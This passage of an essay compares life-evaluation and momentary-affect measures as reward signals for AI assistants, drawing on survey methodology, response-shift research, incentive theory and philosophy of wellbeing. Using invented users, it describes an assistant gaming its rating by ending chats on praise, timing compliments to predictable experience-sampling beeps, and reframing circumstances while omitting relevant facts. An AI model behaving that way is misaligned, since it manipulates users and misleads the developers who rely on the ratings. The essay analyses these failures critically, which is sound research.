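# Life evaluations and momentary affect as rewards for AI assistants: which is easier to manipulate, and which tracks how lives go

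## The measures, and why an assistant might be rewarded on them

Subjective wellbeing is how people experience and judge their own lives. Psychologists and statistical offices measure it by asking people to rate their life as a whole, to say how they feel at that moment, or to describe the previous day. Such questions are now routine in official statistics, and close to 90% of OECD member countries, most of them rich, collected data on life satisfaction by 2023, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). Some researchers now propose using answers of this kind to judge, and perhaps to train, the AI assistants that people consult about their marriages, jobs and worries. A system trained that way would learn to do whatever raises the answers, so it matters in practice how people arrive at them.

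An invented user, a nurse, fills in three questionnaires on the same evening. On the first, she places her life on step 7 of a ladder numbered from 0 to 10. On the second, she rates how happy she feels right now as 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, because she has just argued with her sister. On the third, she rates how much she enjoyed each part of yesterday on the same 0 to 6 scale: an hour's commute (3), eight hours on the ward (3), three hours at dinner with friends (5) and two hours of television (4). Her average for the day, weighted by hours, is about 3.6. The three answers differ, but none of them is wrong, because her life is going fairly well, she is upset tonight, and yesterday was an ordinary working day with a good dinner.

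### Judging a life

A life evaluation is a person's overall judgement of their life. One example is the Cantril ladder, which the social researcher Hadley Cantril published in 1965. The polling company Gallup uses it in surveys of more than 150 countries. Respondents are asked to imagine a ladder with numbered steps, where the top "represents the best possible life for you" and the bottom the worst possible. They say which step they stand on now and which they expect to stand on in about five years, and the step's number is the score. Gallup also uses the two answers to sort people into three groups. People at 7 or above now who expect to be at 8 or above count as thriving, those at 4 or below on both count as suffering, and everyone else counts as struggling.

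Respondents decide for themselves what the best possible life contains, which is why Cantril called the scale "self-anchoring". The nurse's 7 therefore depends on both the life she leads and the life she imagines at the top of the scale.

In *The Measure Matters*, Dolan, Kudrna and Stone (2016) analysed ladder answers from 21,736 US residents and found a mean of 7.13 and a standard deviation of about 2. Studies often report a shift as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation of the measure. With a standard deviation of 2, moving a whole group up one step of the ladder would be a *d* of about 0.5.

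Single-item life satisfaction measures use a direct question instead of a ladder. The version in the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) reads "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", with answers from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). Statisticians report the mean and the share of people who answer 4 or below. The guidance for interviewers specifies that the question is meant to elicit a considered judgement, not the respondent's current emotional state.

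The Satisfaction With Life Scale, which the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985, has five statements. Respondents rate their agreement with each on seven points, from strongly disagree to strongly agree. One statement is "I am satisfied with my life". *What does not kill you… mutates and tries again*, a study of personality during the COVID-19 pandemic, reproduces the other four: the respondent's life is in most ways "close to my ideal", its conditions are excellent, they have so far got the important things they want, and if they could live their life over, they would change "almost nothing". Adding up the answers gives a score from 5 to 35, the method used in *Longitudinal Associations Between Short-Term, Repeated, and Sustained Arts Engagement and Well-Being Outcomes*, a study of older adults.

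The five statements take longer to answer than a single satisfaction question, but their scores are more stable. In *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*, Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues (2014) gave several of these measures to more than 4,000 members of an American internet panel. A single satisfaction question took people about 12 seconds and the five statements about 80. Earlier work that they cite found that scores on the five statements correlate at about 0.8 from one occasion to the next, compared with about 0.6 for single questions.

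### Reporting feelings

Experienced wellbeing is how a person feels from moment to moment, summed or averaged over a period. The most direct way to measure it is experience sampling. In their 2005 chapter *Living, and thinking about it*, Kahneman and Riis describe the standard method, in which participants carry a hand-held computer that prompts them at random moments of the waking day to report their situation and feelings. Dolan and colleagues give "how happy do you feel right now?" as a typical question. Each answer is a rating of momentary affect, on a scale that varies between studies. A person's score is the average of these ratings, or the share of them above or below some level. The random timing matters because people who chose when to answer could favour their better hours.

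Experience sampling asks a lot of participants, and in 2004 Kahneman and several colleagues introduced day reconstruction as a more practical substitute. The respondent first writes a short diary of yesterday as a sequence of episodes. For each episode she then notes when it began and ended, what she was doing, where she was and with whom, and she rates a list of feelings from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much). The start and end times make it possible to weight the ratings:

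score = (sum of each episode's length × its rating) ÷ (total time)

For the nurse this is (1×3 + 8×3 + 3×5 + 2×4) ÷ 14, or about 3.6. A plain average of her four ratings is higher, at 3.75, because it counts the dinner as much as the shift. Kahneman and Riis report results from 1,018 working women in Texas, whose mean enjoyment was 4.68 when socialising with friends, 2.97 when commuting alone, and 2.15 when their only recorded activity was dealing with the boss.

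There are lighter versions. The American Time Use Survey, the source of Dolan and colleagues' data, collects the whole day's activities by telephone but takes ratings for only three of them, chosen at random. The OECD recommends adding one column to a time diary, in which people mark each activity from −3 (very unpleasant) to +3 (very pleasant). Such diaries also yield an "unpleasantness index", the share of time that people spend in a bad state. (The OECD's printed formula counts the time with positive feeling, which looks like a slip.)

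Gallup's "yesterday" questions don't require a diary. Interviewers ask respondents whether they experienced a given emotion the day before, yes or no. A country's result for each emotion is the percentage who said yes. Researchers also combine the items. For example, *Les Misérables*, a study of low wellbeing across the world, put people in its lowest group for experienced wellbeing if they said yes to all four of sadness, worry, stress and anger. The OECD's version replaces yes and no with a scale from 0 (not "at all") to 10 ("all of the time"). Its "affect balance" is the mean of four positive items (happy, calm, joyful, smiling or laughing a lot) minus the mean of five negative ones (worried, sad, angry, tired, stressed), so it ranges from −10 to +10.

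The OECD advises against using its questions about how people felt yesterday in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people, because any one person's yesterday may have been unusual. A company could easily exceed that number by pooling answers from a large user base, but it would still have very little evidence about whether a particular conversation helped a particular user.

### Where the split came from

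Researchers were already using Cantril's ladder to collect people's judgements of their lives when Norman Bradburn found in 1969 that good and bad feelings are largely independent, so a person can have plenty of both. Frank Andrews and Stephen Withey confirmed in 1976 that life satisfaction is separable from both kinds of feeling. The US National Research Council's *Conceptualizing Experienced (or Hedonic) Well-Being* (2013) recounts both findings and recommends measuring all three.

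The sharper claim, that feelings are the real thing and judgements a poor copy, belongs to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, started from Jeremy Bentham's idea that each moment has a quality of pleasure or pain. Write *u(t)* for how good or bad a person's experience is at time *t*. Her objective happiness over a period of length *T* is then the average

*H* = (1/*T*) ∫ *u(t)* d*t*

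where the integral runs over the whole period. The ingredients are subjective. The happiness is "objective" only in that a fixed rule combines them, and the person herself never has to form an overall view.

Kahneman and Riis list five assumptions that the rule needs. People must report correctly whether a moment is good or bad. They must be able to rank moments by intensity. Their reports must be comparable between people. The order of good and bad moments must not affect the total, and every moment must carry the same weight whatever its content. The last assumption is the most contentious. It implies that the moment of graduating from college counts for no more than any other equally pleasant moment, although the pleasure of looking forward to it and remembering it also counts.

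Kahneman distrusted overall judgements because of experiments on memory. In one experiment, people held a hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which is still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, people tended to choose the longer one, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. Kahneman and Riis attribute this choice to a tendency to remember an episode by its worst moment and its end, largely ignoring how long it lasted.

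By 2005 Kahneman had retreated from part of this. In a chapter with Riis, he introduced the labels "experienced" and "evaluated" wellbeing and conceded that evaluations are "not simply flawed indicators of objective happiness". People act on their evaluations, as when they decide to divorce or see a therapist, and they care about the story of their lives. The two overlap only in part. Among the Texan women, overall evaluations of life correlated at 0.38 with feelings during the reconstructed day. Kahneman and Riis give no general answer to which one is wellbeing when the two diverge.

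The two labels combine two distinctions, one between judging a life and reporting a feeling, and the other between a report that covers a long stretch of time and a report about this moment. The ladder is a judgement about a long stretch, and experience sampling records feelings in the moment. But a measure can also record a judgement about this moment, or feelings over a long stretch.

| | Right now | Yesterday | In general |
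|---|---|---|---|
| **Feeling** | Experience sampling | Day reconstruction; "yesterday" questions | "How happy are you in general?" |
| **Judgement** | "How satisfied are you at this moment?" | "How satisfied were you with your day?" | Ladder; life satisfaction; Satisfaction With Life Scale |

"How happy are you in general?" is hard to classify because it is about feelings, like a mood rating, but calls for an overall judgment. To answer it, a person has to recall many occasions and combine them, so Kahneman and Riis group the near-identical "How happy are you these days?" with life satisfaction. *Affect and satisfaction time dependency*, an experience-sampling study, gives the usual explanation. People can recall particular events from the last half hour, but they cannot recall enough of them from the last year, so they fill the gap with general beliefs about what sort of person they are.

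The National Research Council's panel likewise says that, in surveys, a question about feelings becomes more like a life evaluation as the period it covers gets longer. If an assistant changed mood ratings more than ladder scores, the reason might be that feelings are easier to change than judgements, or that ratings of a moment are easier to change than ratings of a year. A company choosing a question would need to know which explanation was correct.

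### What it means to reward an assistant on an answer

A reward signal is the score that an AI system is trained to increase. Each reply receives a score, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. This happens whether a reply scored well because it was good or for some other reason.

For chat assistants, the reward usually comes from approval. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the standard method, in which people compare candidate replies and training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. This works when a person can see at once whether the reply succeeded, as with working code or a clear explanation. That is harder to see with personal advice. Anderson and colleagues imagine a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is pleasant to hear and may well be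 true, so it wins the comparison each time. Repeated for weeks, it can keep the user from looking honestly at the situation, but comparisons of single replies don't measure that harm.

Timing makes this worse. The results of advice show up late, when it is hard to tell which of many replies contributed to them. Approval is immediate and plentiful, so training tends to favor it.

One option is to ask users later how they are doing. Anderson and colleagues propose this, listing the Satisfaction With Life Scale among the instruments for studies and allowing follow-up answers as training signals only "where validated". Users ask assistants about divorces, debts and insomnia, and no single record of outcomes covers all of these. The OECD considers subjective measures, such as wellbeing questions, particularly good at capturing the combined effect of events in several parts of life. Such questions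 also let users judge their own lives, so the company has less need to decide for them what a good life is.

A mood rating at the end of a chat is convenient for training because it is quick to collect and easy to connect with the conversation. But it is uncomfortably similar to the approval rating it would replace. A ladder score collected some weeks later is harder to connect with the conversation, because much else will have happened to the user in between.

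Researchers designed these measures for surveys, in which an interviewer reads a fixed script and has no stake in the answer. An assistant may have spent an hour talking with the nurse about her sister before she gives her rating, and its training may have reinforced ways of talking that raised earlier users' ratings.

One question is which measure such an assistant could shift most easily without improving the user's life. A measure's manipulability is how far and how easily someone can raise it by means that leave the respondent no better off. A second question is which measure best tracks how users' lives go, in their circumstances, choices and health. Answering the second does not settle the first, because a measure may track lives well in a survey, where nobody is trying to move it, but badly once a system has learned to raise it.

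## When a higher score is not a better life

Suppose that the nurse uses an assistant for a month and moves from 7 to 8 on the ladder. Her life may have improved. But she may also have answered on a good evening, or she may now picture a more modest life at the top of the ladder. An equation keeps these possibilities apart:

change in report = *a* · Δ*L* + *b* · Δ*M* + *c* · Δ*S* + noise

Here Δ*L* is the change in how her life is going, and Δ*M* is the change in her mood while she answers. Δ*S* is the change in how she uses the scale, which is positive when the same life now gets a higher number. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* depend on the question and show how strongly each change moves the answer. Noise covers accidents, such as a slip of the thumb, that push answers up as often as down.

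Health researchers have studied a version of this problem for decades, because some patients with life-threatening diseases report a stable or even improving quality of life. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) defines "response shift" as the effect that occurs whenever a change in what researchers want to measure does not fully explain a change in scores. Response shift is what the second and third terms of the equation contribute.

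Their example of a change in scale use is a patient who rates his chronic back pain as 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. He then has renal colic, which is far worse than any pain he had felt before, and afterwards rates the same back pain as 3. This is scale recalibration, a change in what a respondent takes the points of the scale to mean. Because a pain rating describes the present moment, the example also suggests that momentary ratings are subject to recalibration.

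The third term must also cover demand effects, in which a respondent gives a higher number because she senses that the asker would like one. Her score can rise even if her life, her mood and her private opinion of both stay the same.

### A worked example

The manipulability of a measure can now have a more exact definition, as the share of a gain that comes through the second and third terms. Leaving out the noise, it is

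(*b* · Δ*M* + *c* · Δ*S*) ÷ (*a* · Δ*L* + *b* · Δ*M* + *c* · Δ*S*)

If a score rises only because life has improved, the share of the rise not due to a better life is zero. The share is 100% if life has not changed, and above 100% if life has got worse. It depends on both the question and what the person or system talking to the respondent does.

Suppose a nurse is in conflict with her ward manager about night shifts. The numbers here are invented and are points on a scale from 0 to 10. An assistant could help her prepare for the conversation she has been avoiding, which would improve her life by 0.5 but leave her slightly tense when the chat ends, lowering her mood by 0.2. Or it could let the conflict drop and end the chat by praising her patience and dedication. The praise would not improve her life, but it would raise her mood by 1.5 and lead her to rate her life 0.2 higher.

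Two questions might follow the chat. The momentary question, "How happy do you feel right now?", has weights of 0.3 for life, 1.0 for mood and 0.3 for scale use. The life-evaluation ladder has weights of 0.8 for life, 0.1 for mood and 1.0 for scale use.

| | Helping with the conflict | Ending on praise |
|---|---|---|
| Change in life, Δ*L* | +0.5 | 0 |
| Change in mood, Δ*M* | −0.2 | +1.5 |
| Change in scale use, Δ*S* | 0 | +0.2 |
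| **Momentary item** | −0.05 | 1.56 |
| **Ladder** | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| **Ladder, if scale use does not move** | 0.38 | 0.15 |

Helping scores below zero on the momentary-affect item, so an assistant that said nothing would score higher than one that helped. Praise scores much higher than either. On the life-evaluation ladder, helping scores highest, but only by a small margin.

If the assistant did both things, her momentary rating would rise by 1.51 points, of which 0.15 would come from the improvement in her life, so the rating's manipulability would be about 90%. Her ladder rating would rise by 0.73 points, of which 0.40 would come from that improvement, so its manipulability would be about 45%.

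Praise adds 0.35 points on the ladder, 0.20 through scale use and 0.15 through mood. Helping adds 0.38. To match that through mood alone, praise would have to lift the nurse's mood by 3.8 points, which is a lot for a compliment. With the mood effect in the table, praise would match helping if it added 0.23 through scale use instead of 0.20. A company that chose the ladder because passing moods hardly affect it would therefore be protected against the smaller problem, but not against shifts in scale use.

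This conclusion depends on the weights, which experiments can estimate. Someone who thinks that mood strongly affects life evaluations will want a larger *b* for the ladder. There is reason to expect a large *c*, because respondents define the top and bottom of the ladder themselves, and an assistant that talks with them about their hopes is talking about those two points.

A change in how people use a scale can also lower the score of an assistant that helped them. Vanier and colleagues recount the study for which education researchers coined the term "response shift" in 1979. After a programme intended to make them less dogmatic, participants rated themselves as more dogmatic, yet in interviews they described the programme as beneficial. The researchers' explanation was that participants had acquired a stricter idea of dogmatism.

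Something similar could happen to the nurse. If the assistant explains what her contract entitles her to, her life may improve by 0.5, while her standard for a good working life rises by more. With a scale shift of −0.5, her ladder score falls by 0.1, and training on that score would discourage the assistant from explaining her contract.

As a remedy, the same researchers proposed asking people afterwards to rate how they were before, so that both ratings use the new standard. This relies on memory, and Vanier and colleagues warn that people may infer their past partly from their beliefs about change. Someone who expects to have improved may remember a worse starting point than she had. An assistant that kept telling the nurse how far she had come would raise that corrected score as well.

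### Precise measures that reward the wrong work

Economists have analysed the same difficulty in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker who divides effort among several tasks. Write *t* for the list of efforts. They produce a benefit *B*(*t*) for the employer, who may be unable to observe it, and a set of measurable signals

*x* = *μ*(*t*) + *ε*

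where *μ*(*t*) is the part that depends on the worker and *ε* is noise. If pay is *α* · *x* plus a fixed sum, the worker chooses the efforts that make *α* · *μ*(*t*) − *C*(*t*) as large as possible, where *C*(*t*) is what the effort costs the worker. The employer's benefit does not appear in that expression. The worker serves it only so far as the signals happen to rise with it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing and concentrate on the basic skills tested. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the opponents can be right, and that a fixed wage may be the best contract even when some tasks can be measured well. The case for rewarding one activity weakens as the other activities that compete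 for the same attention become harder to measure.

Besides this kind of neglect, their model allows for activities that the employer does not want at all but that can move the measure, as when a manager manipulates the accounts. In 1989 a school in Greenville, South Carolina, caught a teacher who had given pupils the answers to a state test to improve her performance rating. An assistant that avoids the nurse's conflict because the subject makes her tense resembles the teacher who drops creative writing, while one that ends the conversation with praise just before the rating is closer to the teacher in Greenville.

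Measuring more precisely does not fix such failures. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) showed that a contract based on something other than the employer's real objective will generally give imperfect incentives, even to a worker who does not mind risky pay. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) separates a performance measure's risk, which comes from noise, from its distortion, which comes from a mismatch between what raises the measure and what the employer values.

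In the nurse's case, for example, suppose the noise in one user's change of score has a standard deviation of 2 points. Averaging over 10,000 users reduces the uncertainty to about 0.02. The company could then conclude, confidently and correctly, that ending on praise raises ladder scores by about 0.35. Collecting more answers would increase the company's confidence, but it wouldn't make the praise more useful.

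We can draw distortion as an angle on a graph with the effect of helping on one axis and the effect of praise on the other. Improvement in life points along the helping axis, since praise contributes nothing to it. The ladder's direction is about 43 degrees away, or about 22 degrees if scale use does not change. The momentary item's direction is about 92 degrees away, so an assistant that followed it would put all its effort into praise and very slightly avoid helping. These angles are based on invented numbers, but the same calculation would work with measured ones.

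The rough equivalent of Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage is to leave the rating out of the assistant's training and use it only for study. They also point out that an employer who cannot measure work well may restrict what the worker does instead of changing the pay. One such restriction would be a rule that an assistant must not discuss a user's ratings or be present when she gives them.

### When the pleasant moment is real

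The example assumed that praise does nothing for the nurse's life. A reader could fairly object that she enjoyed the praise. Her mood rose, and her answer to "How happy do you feel right now?" was correct.

The mistake comes later, when someone treats that moment as representative of her day. Suppose the glow lasts ten minutes and she is awake for 16 hours, or 960 minutes. A gain of 1.5 points for ten minutes raises her daily average by about 0.016 points. If the company uses the rating at the end of the chat for the whole day, it credits the assistant with a gain of 1.5 points, which is 96 times the actual gain.

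Experience sampling avoids this by asking at random times, but an assistant can undo that protection by making the sampled moments pleasant or by timing the questions to arrive at good moments. For momentary affect, then, the second term of the equation contains some real wellbeing. The amount depends on how long the mood lasts and how much a pleasant feeling is worth, and philosophers disagree about the latter.

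### What it is for a life to go well

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what is good for a person in itself (Happier Lives Institute, *The philosophy of wellbeing*, 2025). Money does not qualify, because it is good only for what it brings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* adds that what is good *for* someone can differ from what is morally good. If the nurse gives money to charity, that may be admirable whether or not it makes her own life better.

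Derek Parfit sorted theories of wellbeing into three types in 1984, and most philosophers have used his list since. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, which argues for a taxonomy with more types, quotes his definitions. On hedonistic theories, the best thing for someone is whatever would make their life happiest. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is whatever would best fulfil their desires throughout their life. On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whatever they happen to want. The list omits a view held by many social scientists, that a life goes well to the extent that the person is satisfied with it.

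Two invented users illustrate the differences. The first is a man who lives alone and spends most of his waking hours with a companion chatbot, a program that acts as a friend or partner. He knows it is a program. He enjoys the conversations, reports a good mood whenever asked, and rates his life at step 8 of the ladder. But he has stopped seeing the three friends he used to meet every week and has given up his plan to train as a teacher.

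In the other case, a woman rents a cold, damp flat and does not know that her landlord owes her repairs. Over several months, an assistant teaches her to compare herself with people who have no home. Her answer to the ladder question rises from 4 to 7, although the flat is still damp.

#### Hedonism

For a hedonist, wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Bentham measured each experience by its duration and intensity, much as Kahneman's time-weighted average does. The companion user has many pleasant hours, so by this standard his life is going well. But he might have enjoyed evenings with his friends more, in which case his life is going worse than it would have gone with them. Ratings of his present mood can't show whether this is so, because they don't measure how he would have felt on those evenings.

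Critics have long complained that judging pleasure only by its duration and intensity treats all pleasures alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a soul in heaven who may choose between a fulfilling human life of 80 years and the life of an oyster, barely conscious and mildly pleasant, for as long as the soul likes. If only duration and intensity count, the oyster's life must be better once it is long enough. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster's was, although some accept that a long enough oyster's life would be better.

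John Stuart Mill answered that pleasures also differ in quality, and that people who have experienced two pleasures can judge which is better. An admirer of Mill might say that the companion user has swapped better pleasures for worse ones. Neither the momentary item nor the day reconstruction measures the quality of pleasures.

Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that how life feels from the inside is not all that matters. He imagined a machine that could give a person any experience she liked, such as writing a great novel, while she floated in a tank. Inside, she would believe that it was all happening. If only the feeling mattered, there would be no reason to refuse, yet many people would. Nozick took this to mean that people want to do things and be a certain sort of person, as well as experience it. Hedonists reply that people may be reluctant because they distrust the machine or are attached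 to the lives they already have.

The companion user is only partly like the person in Nozick's tank. He knows he is talking to a program, he can stop, and some of what he learns or decides there may be real achievement. But if part of his contentment comes from feeling loved, and the program does not love him, that part rests on a false belief, as does the satisfaction of someone in the tank who thinks he has written a novel.

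How to judge the tenant's case depends on whether she feels better, which we can't tell from her ladder answer. She may have adapted, so that she minds the cold less and her mornings are less miserable, which a hedonist would count as a real gain. Or her mornings may feel the same, and she may only have changed what she means by a 7.

Adaptation and scale recalibration are hard to tell apart even in careful research. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* starts from the finding that people with an illness or disability generally rate their lives higher than outsiders expect. Outsiders focus on the disability and forget that people adapt. But the paper also describes patients recovering from surgery who reported no improvement, and recalibration may have hidden their recovery. For the tenant, ratings of yesterday's episodes would help, since a shift in the scale she uses to judge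 her life need not change how she rates an hour in a cold kitchen.

#### Life satisfaction

On a life-satisfaction theory, both users are doing well because both are satisfied with their lives. The tenant used to be dissatisfied, so her life has improved by about as much as her score has risen, and the repairs matter only if they would make her more satisfied.

The life-satisfaction theory is appealing because it lets people set their own standard. *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being*, a draft article from 2025, argues that hedonism is less subjective than it looks, because it judges everyone's life by how they feel, whether or not they accept that standard. It compares two imaginary people. One reports 5 for positive feelings, 5 for negative feelings and 9 for life satisfaction, and the other reports 8, 2 and 6. The second person feels better but is less satisfied. Averaging each person's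 three scores hides a disagreement about what a good life is.

Feelings do not explain all of life satisfaction. According to the draft, the rest should not be treated as error, since it may reflect what the person cares about. So if the nurse's ladder score rises while her mood stays flat, that alone is not evidence of a scale shift.

The philosopher Daniel Haybron objects that life satisfaction depends on a person's values as well as on how her life is going. Someone who thinks people should be grateful may say she is satisfied with a hard life, while someone with a better life may refuse to say so because she thinks satisfaction is complacent. Both can be sincere and well informed. Satisfaction also depends on the perspective a person takes. For example, she could reasonably compare her life with a neighbour's, with her own youth or with what might have gone wrong.

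If Haybron is right, an assistant could raise ladder scores by encouraging gratitude, without lying or making anyone's life better, roughly as the tenant's assistant did.

Michael Plant raises a further problem, which he calls whimsicality. If satisfaction is all that matters, people seem able to change how well their lives go just by changing their minds about them. He also argues that the theory is a kind of desire theory, because being satisfied with one's life means judging that it matches what one wants from it overall.

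A natural fix is to count satisfaction only when it is informed and autonomous, as L. W. Sumner required. The person must know the relevant facts about her life, and her standards must be her own rather than the product of pressure or conditioning. The tenant fails the first condition, because she does not know about the repairs, and probably fails the second. The companion user may meet both. The ladder includes neither condition, so a 7 counts the same whether or not the person knew the relevant facts.

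#### Desires

On a desire theory, how well people's lives go depends on whether they get what they want, which may differ from how they feel about it. If the tenant still wants a dry flat, feeling reconciled to a damp one does not make her better off. The companion user's case depends on which of his desires count, since he wanted to teach for ten years but now wants to carry on as he is. Parfit's wording, "throughout his life", gives the earlier desire some weight but does not settle how much, and people sometimes outgrow their ambitions.

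The tenant may also stop wanting the dry flat, which is a deeper problem. Vanier and colleagues quote a definition of adaptive preferences as the unconscious changing of preferences in light of the options available. The economist Amartya Sen made this a central objection to judging lives by either pleasure or desire. He argued that people in lasting deprivation often learn to enjoy small comforts and to want only what seems possible, because otherwise they would grieve constantly. Judging their lives by their happiness or fulfilled desires would therefore understate how deprived they are.

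Sen had in mind poverty and the position of women, where people adjust after years of having no choice. An assistant that talks with a user every evening could produce the same adjustment faster.

Desire theorists usually respond by counting the desires someone would have if she were well informed. The tenant would presumably want the repairs if told about them. Survey questions don't measure such desires, so a company would have to inform users before asking what they want.

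#### Objective lists

Objective list theories give the simplest account of the tenant's case. If health and decent shelter are good for people, and she has no more of either, then her life is no better, apart from any value in feeling calmer. On these theories, the companion user's contentment does not cancel his loss of friends and a vocation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Martin Seligman's list has five items: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. The companion user has plenty of the first two, but it is debatable whether his tie to the chatbot counts as a relationship.

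The obvious problem is who decides what goes on the list. According to *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being*, Diener left such theories out of his measures of subjective wellbeing because they rest on particular values that may not suit every person or culture. If a company trained an assistant to move users towards the company's own list, the assistant would try to change the life of a hermit who was already happy.

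### Which changes count as manipulation

These theories put the same effect in different terms of the equation. On a simple life-satisfaction theory, the tenant's rise from 4 to 7 is entirely a change in life, so the ladder's manipulability in her case is zero. On an objective list theory, the rise is almost entirely a change in scale use, so the manipulability is close to 100%. Any figure for manipulability therefore depends on a view of what makes a life go well, and anyone who publishes such a figure ought to state that view.

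The theories of well-being do agree about some effects. If an assistant mentions that most people in the nurse's position choose 8 on the ladder question, and she chooses 8 to fit in, no theory counts that as an improvement in her life. If the assistant saves its compliments for the minute before the question, a hedonist can count ten pleasant minutes as a benefit, but the other theories find hardly any. A fair comparison of measures can rely heavily on cases like these.

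Reframing, or helping someone see the same facts differently, is harder to classify as help or manipulation, since much good advice consists of it. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 qualitative studies in health, links recalibration to comparisons with one's own earlier health or with people in poorer health, and to what patients had expected. A friend might bring up any of these out of kindness. An assistant can use much the same words whether it is trying to help the patient or to raise the score.

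One test is whether the assistant raised the score by telling the truth. If a student fails an exam and wrongly concludes that she has ruined her life, correcting her makes her next ladder answer more accurate as well as higher. The tenant's assistant also said only true things, since some people do have no home, but it left out the repairs, the one fact that bore on what the tenant could do. Leaving out facts can mislead as much as lying, so the test has to cover what the assistant omits.

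It also matters whether the circumstances can change. Vanier and colleagues use the term "reprioritisation" for what happens when someone left with permanent motor deficits by a car crash comes to value friendships more than physical ability. Encouraging this seems clearly helpful, because the person can't regain the lost abilities but can still build a good life around other things. The same reasoning doesn't apply to someone living in a damp flat, because repairs would fix the problem.

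Kahneman and Riis note that social movements begin when dissatisfied people agree on what is causing their dissatisfaction and what to do about it. If an assistant reconciled thousands of tenants to flats that needed repairs, the average ladder score would rise and landlords would face fewer complaints. Reframing can help a tenant get through the winter while she waits for repairs, but it should accompany practical help rather than replace it.

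Another test is whether the user would accept the influence if she knew how it worked. People pay therapists to change how they think, and a therapist can explain the method without making it less effective. But a user would not accept the influence if the assistant told her, "I reminded you of people who are worse off because users who hear that give higher ratings." The nurse might be glad to be reminded that she handles most shifts well, and still resent learning that the assistant had timed the reminder for the survey.

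Investigators can apply this test without finding an intention inside an AI system, by asking why training reinforced a reply. The higher score is a by-product if the assistant would have learned to offer the same perspective even when no rating followed, because users found it sound on reflection. But if only the rating explains why the reply was reinforced, the reframing is manipulation, even if every sentence in it is true.

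Some cases remain unclear. Suppose the companion user's chatbot encourages him to appreciate his quiet life, and he agrees after thinking it over for a week, knowing what he gave up. Sumner's conditions seem to hold, and a life-satisfaction theorist would say the chatbot helped him. An objective-list theorist would still want to know why the chatbot never suggested calling a friend, and whether his ratings tended to fall on the days he called one.

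## Momentary affect and experience sampling: changing the moment or choosing it

According to the National Research Council's *Measuring Experienced Well-Being* (2013), methods like experience sampling are "often regarded as the gold standard" for measuring feelings, although they are hard to extend to a whole population. A company with an app on millions of phones can reach people more easily, but its assistant also talks to the people being surveyed and could influence their answers.

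In *The effects of sampling frequency and questionnaire length on perceived burden, compliance*, Eisele, Vachon and colleagues lent phones to 163 students in Belgium for 14 days. The phones beeped three, six or nine times a day, at partly random moments between 9:00 and 22:30. Students had 90 seconds to open the questionnaire before it disappeared, then 90 seconds to answer each question. Questions in this kind of study have to be about the present moment. In *Momentary PERMA*, Heshmati, Kibrislioglu Uysal and colleagues (2023) adapted an existing wellbeing questionnaire for use by text message, changing "In general, how often do you feel joyful?" to "How joyful do you feel right now?" Researchers then average whatever answers they receive.

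A person's score therefore depends on when the signals come, which ones she misses, how she answers the others and how the researchers combine her answers. An assistant that talks to her could influence the score at each of these steps.

### When the signal comes

If the assistant can't predict when the phone will prompt the user for a mood rating, cheering the user up at one particular moment is unlikely to raise its reward much. When the rating comes at the end of each chat, the assistant can predict the timing and controls its side of the conversation in the minutes before.

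Beeps can be somewhat predictable even when their schedule is partly random. Eisele and colleagues' nine-beep condition divided the day into nine 90-minute windows with one beep in each. If the beep is equally likely at any minute of its window, the chance of a beep in the next ten minutes is one in nine at the start. After 80 minutes without a beep, one is certain in the next ten. An assistant with access to the times of earlier beeps could learn to save its compliments for the end of a window with no beep so far. It wouldn't need to be told the schedule, because compliments at those times would have earned more reward. If every minute had the same chance of a beep regardless of earlier ones, the assistant couldn't use past beeps to predict the next, but some users would get three beeps in an hour and none all afternoon.

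### How easily the answer moves

Psychologists have deliberately changed people's moods for decades. In a typical mood induction, they show participants a film clip, play them music or ask them to recall a personal memory, then ask them to rate how they feel. *The manipulation of affect* (Joseph, Chan and colleagues, 2020) combined 874 samples, totalling 53,509 participants, and found an average effect of 1.32 standard deviations. If momentary ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, this effect is about 2 points.

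This average covers sad and angry moods as well as happy ones, and an assistant rewarded for users' mood would mostly induce happy ones. *How effective are films in inducing positive and negative emotional states?* (Fernández-Aguilar, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues, 2019) compared positive and negative film clips with neutral ones across 45 studies. The positive clips raised ratings of pleasantness by about 1.2 standard deviations, and the negative clips lowered them by about 1.5. The paper also describes the first quantitative review of mood induction (Westermann and colleagues, 1996), which compared 11 kinds of induction and found that films had the largest effect on both positive and negative mood.

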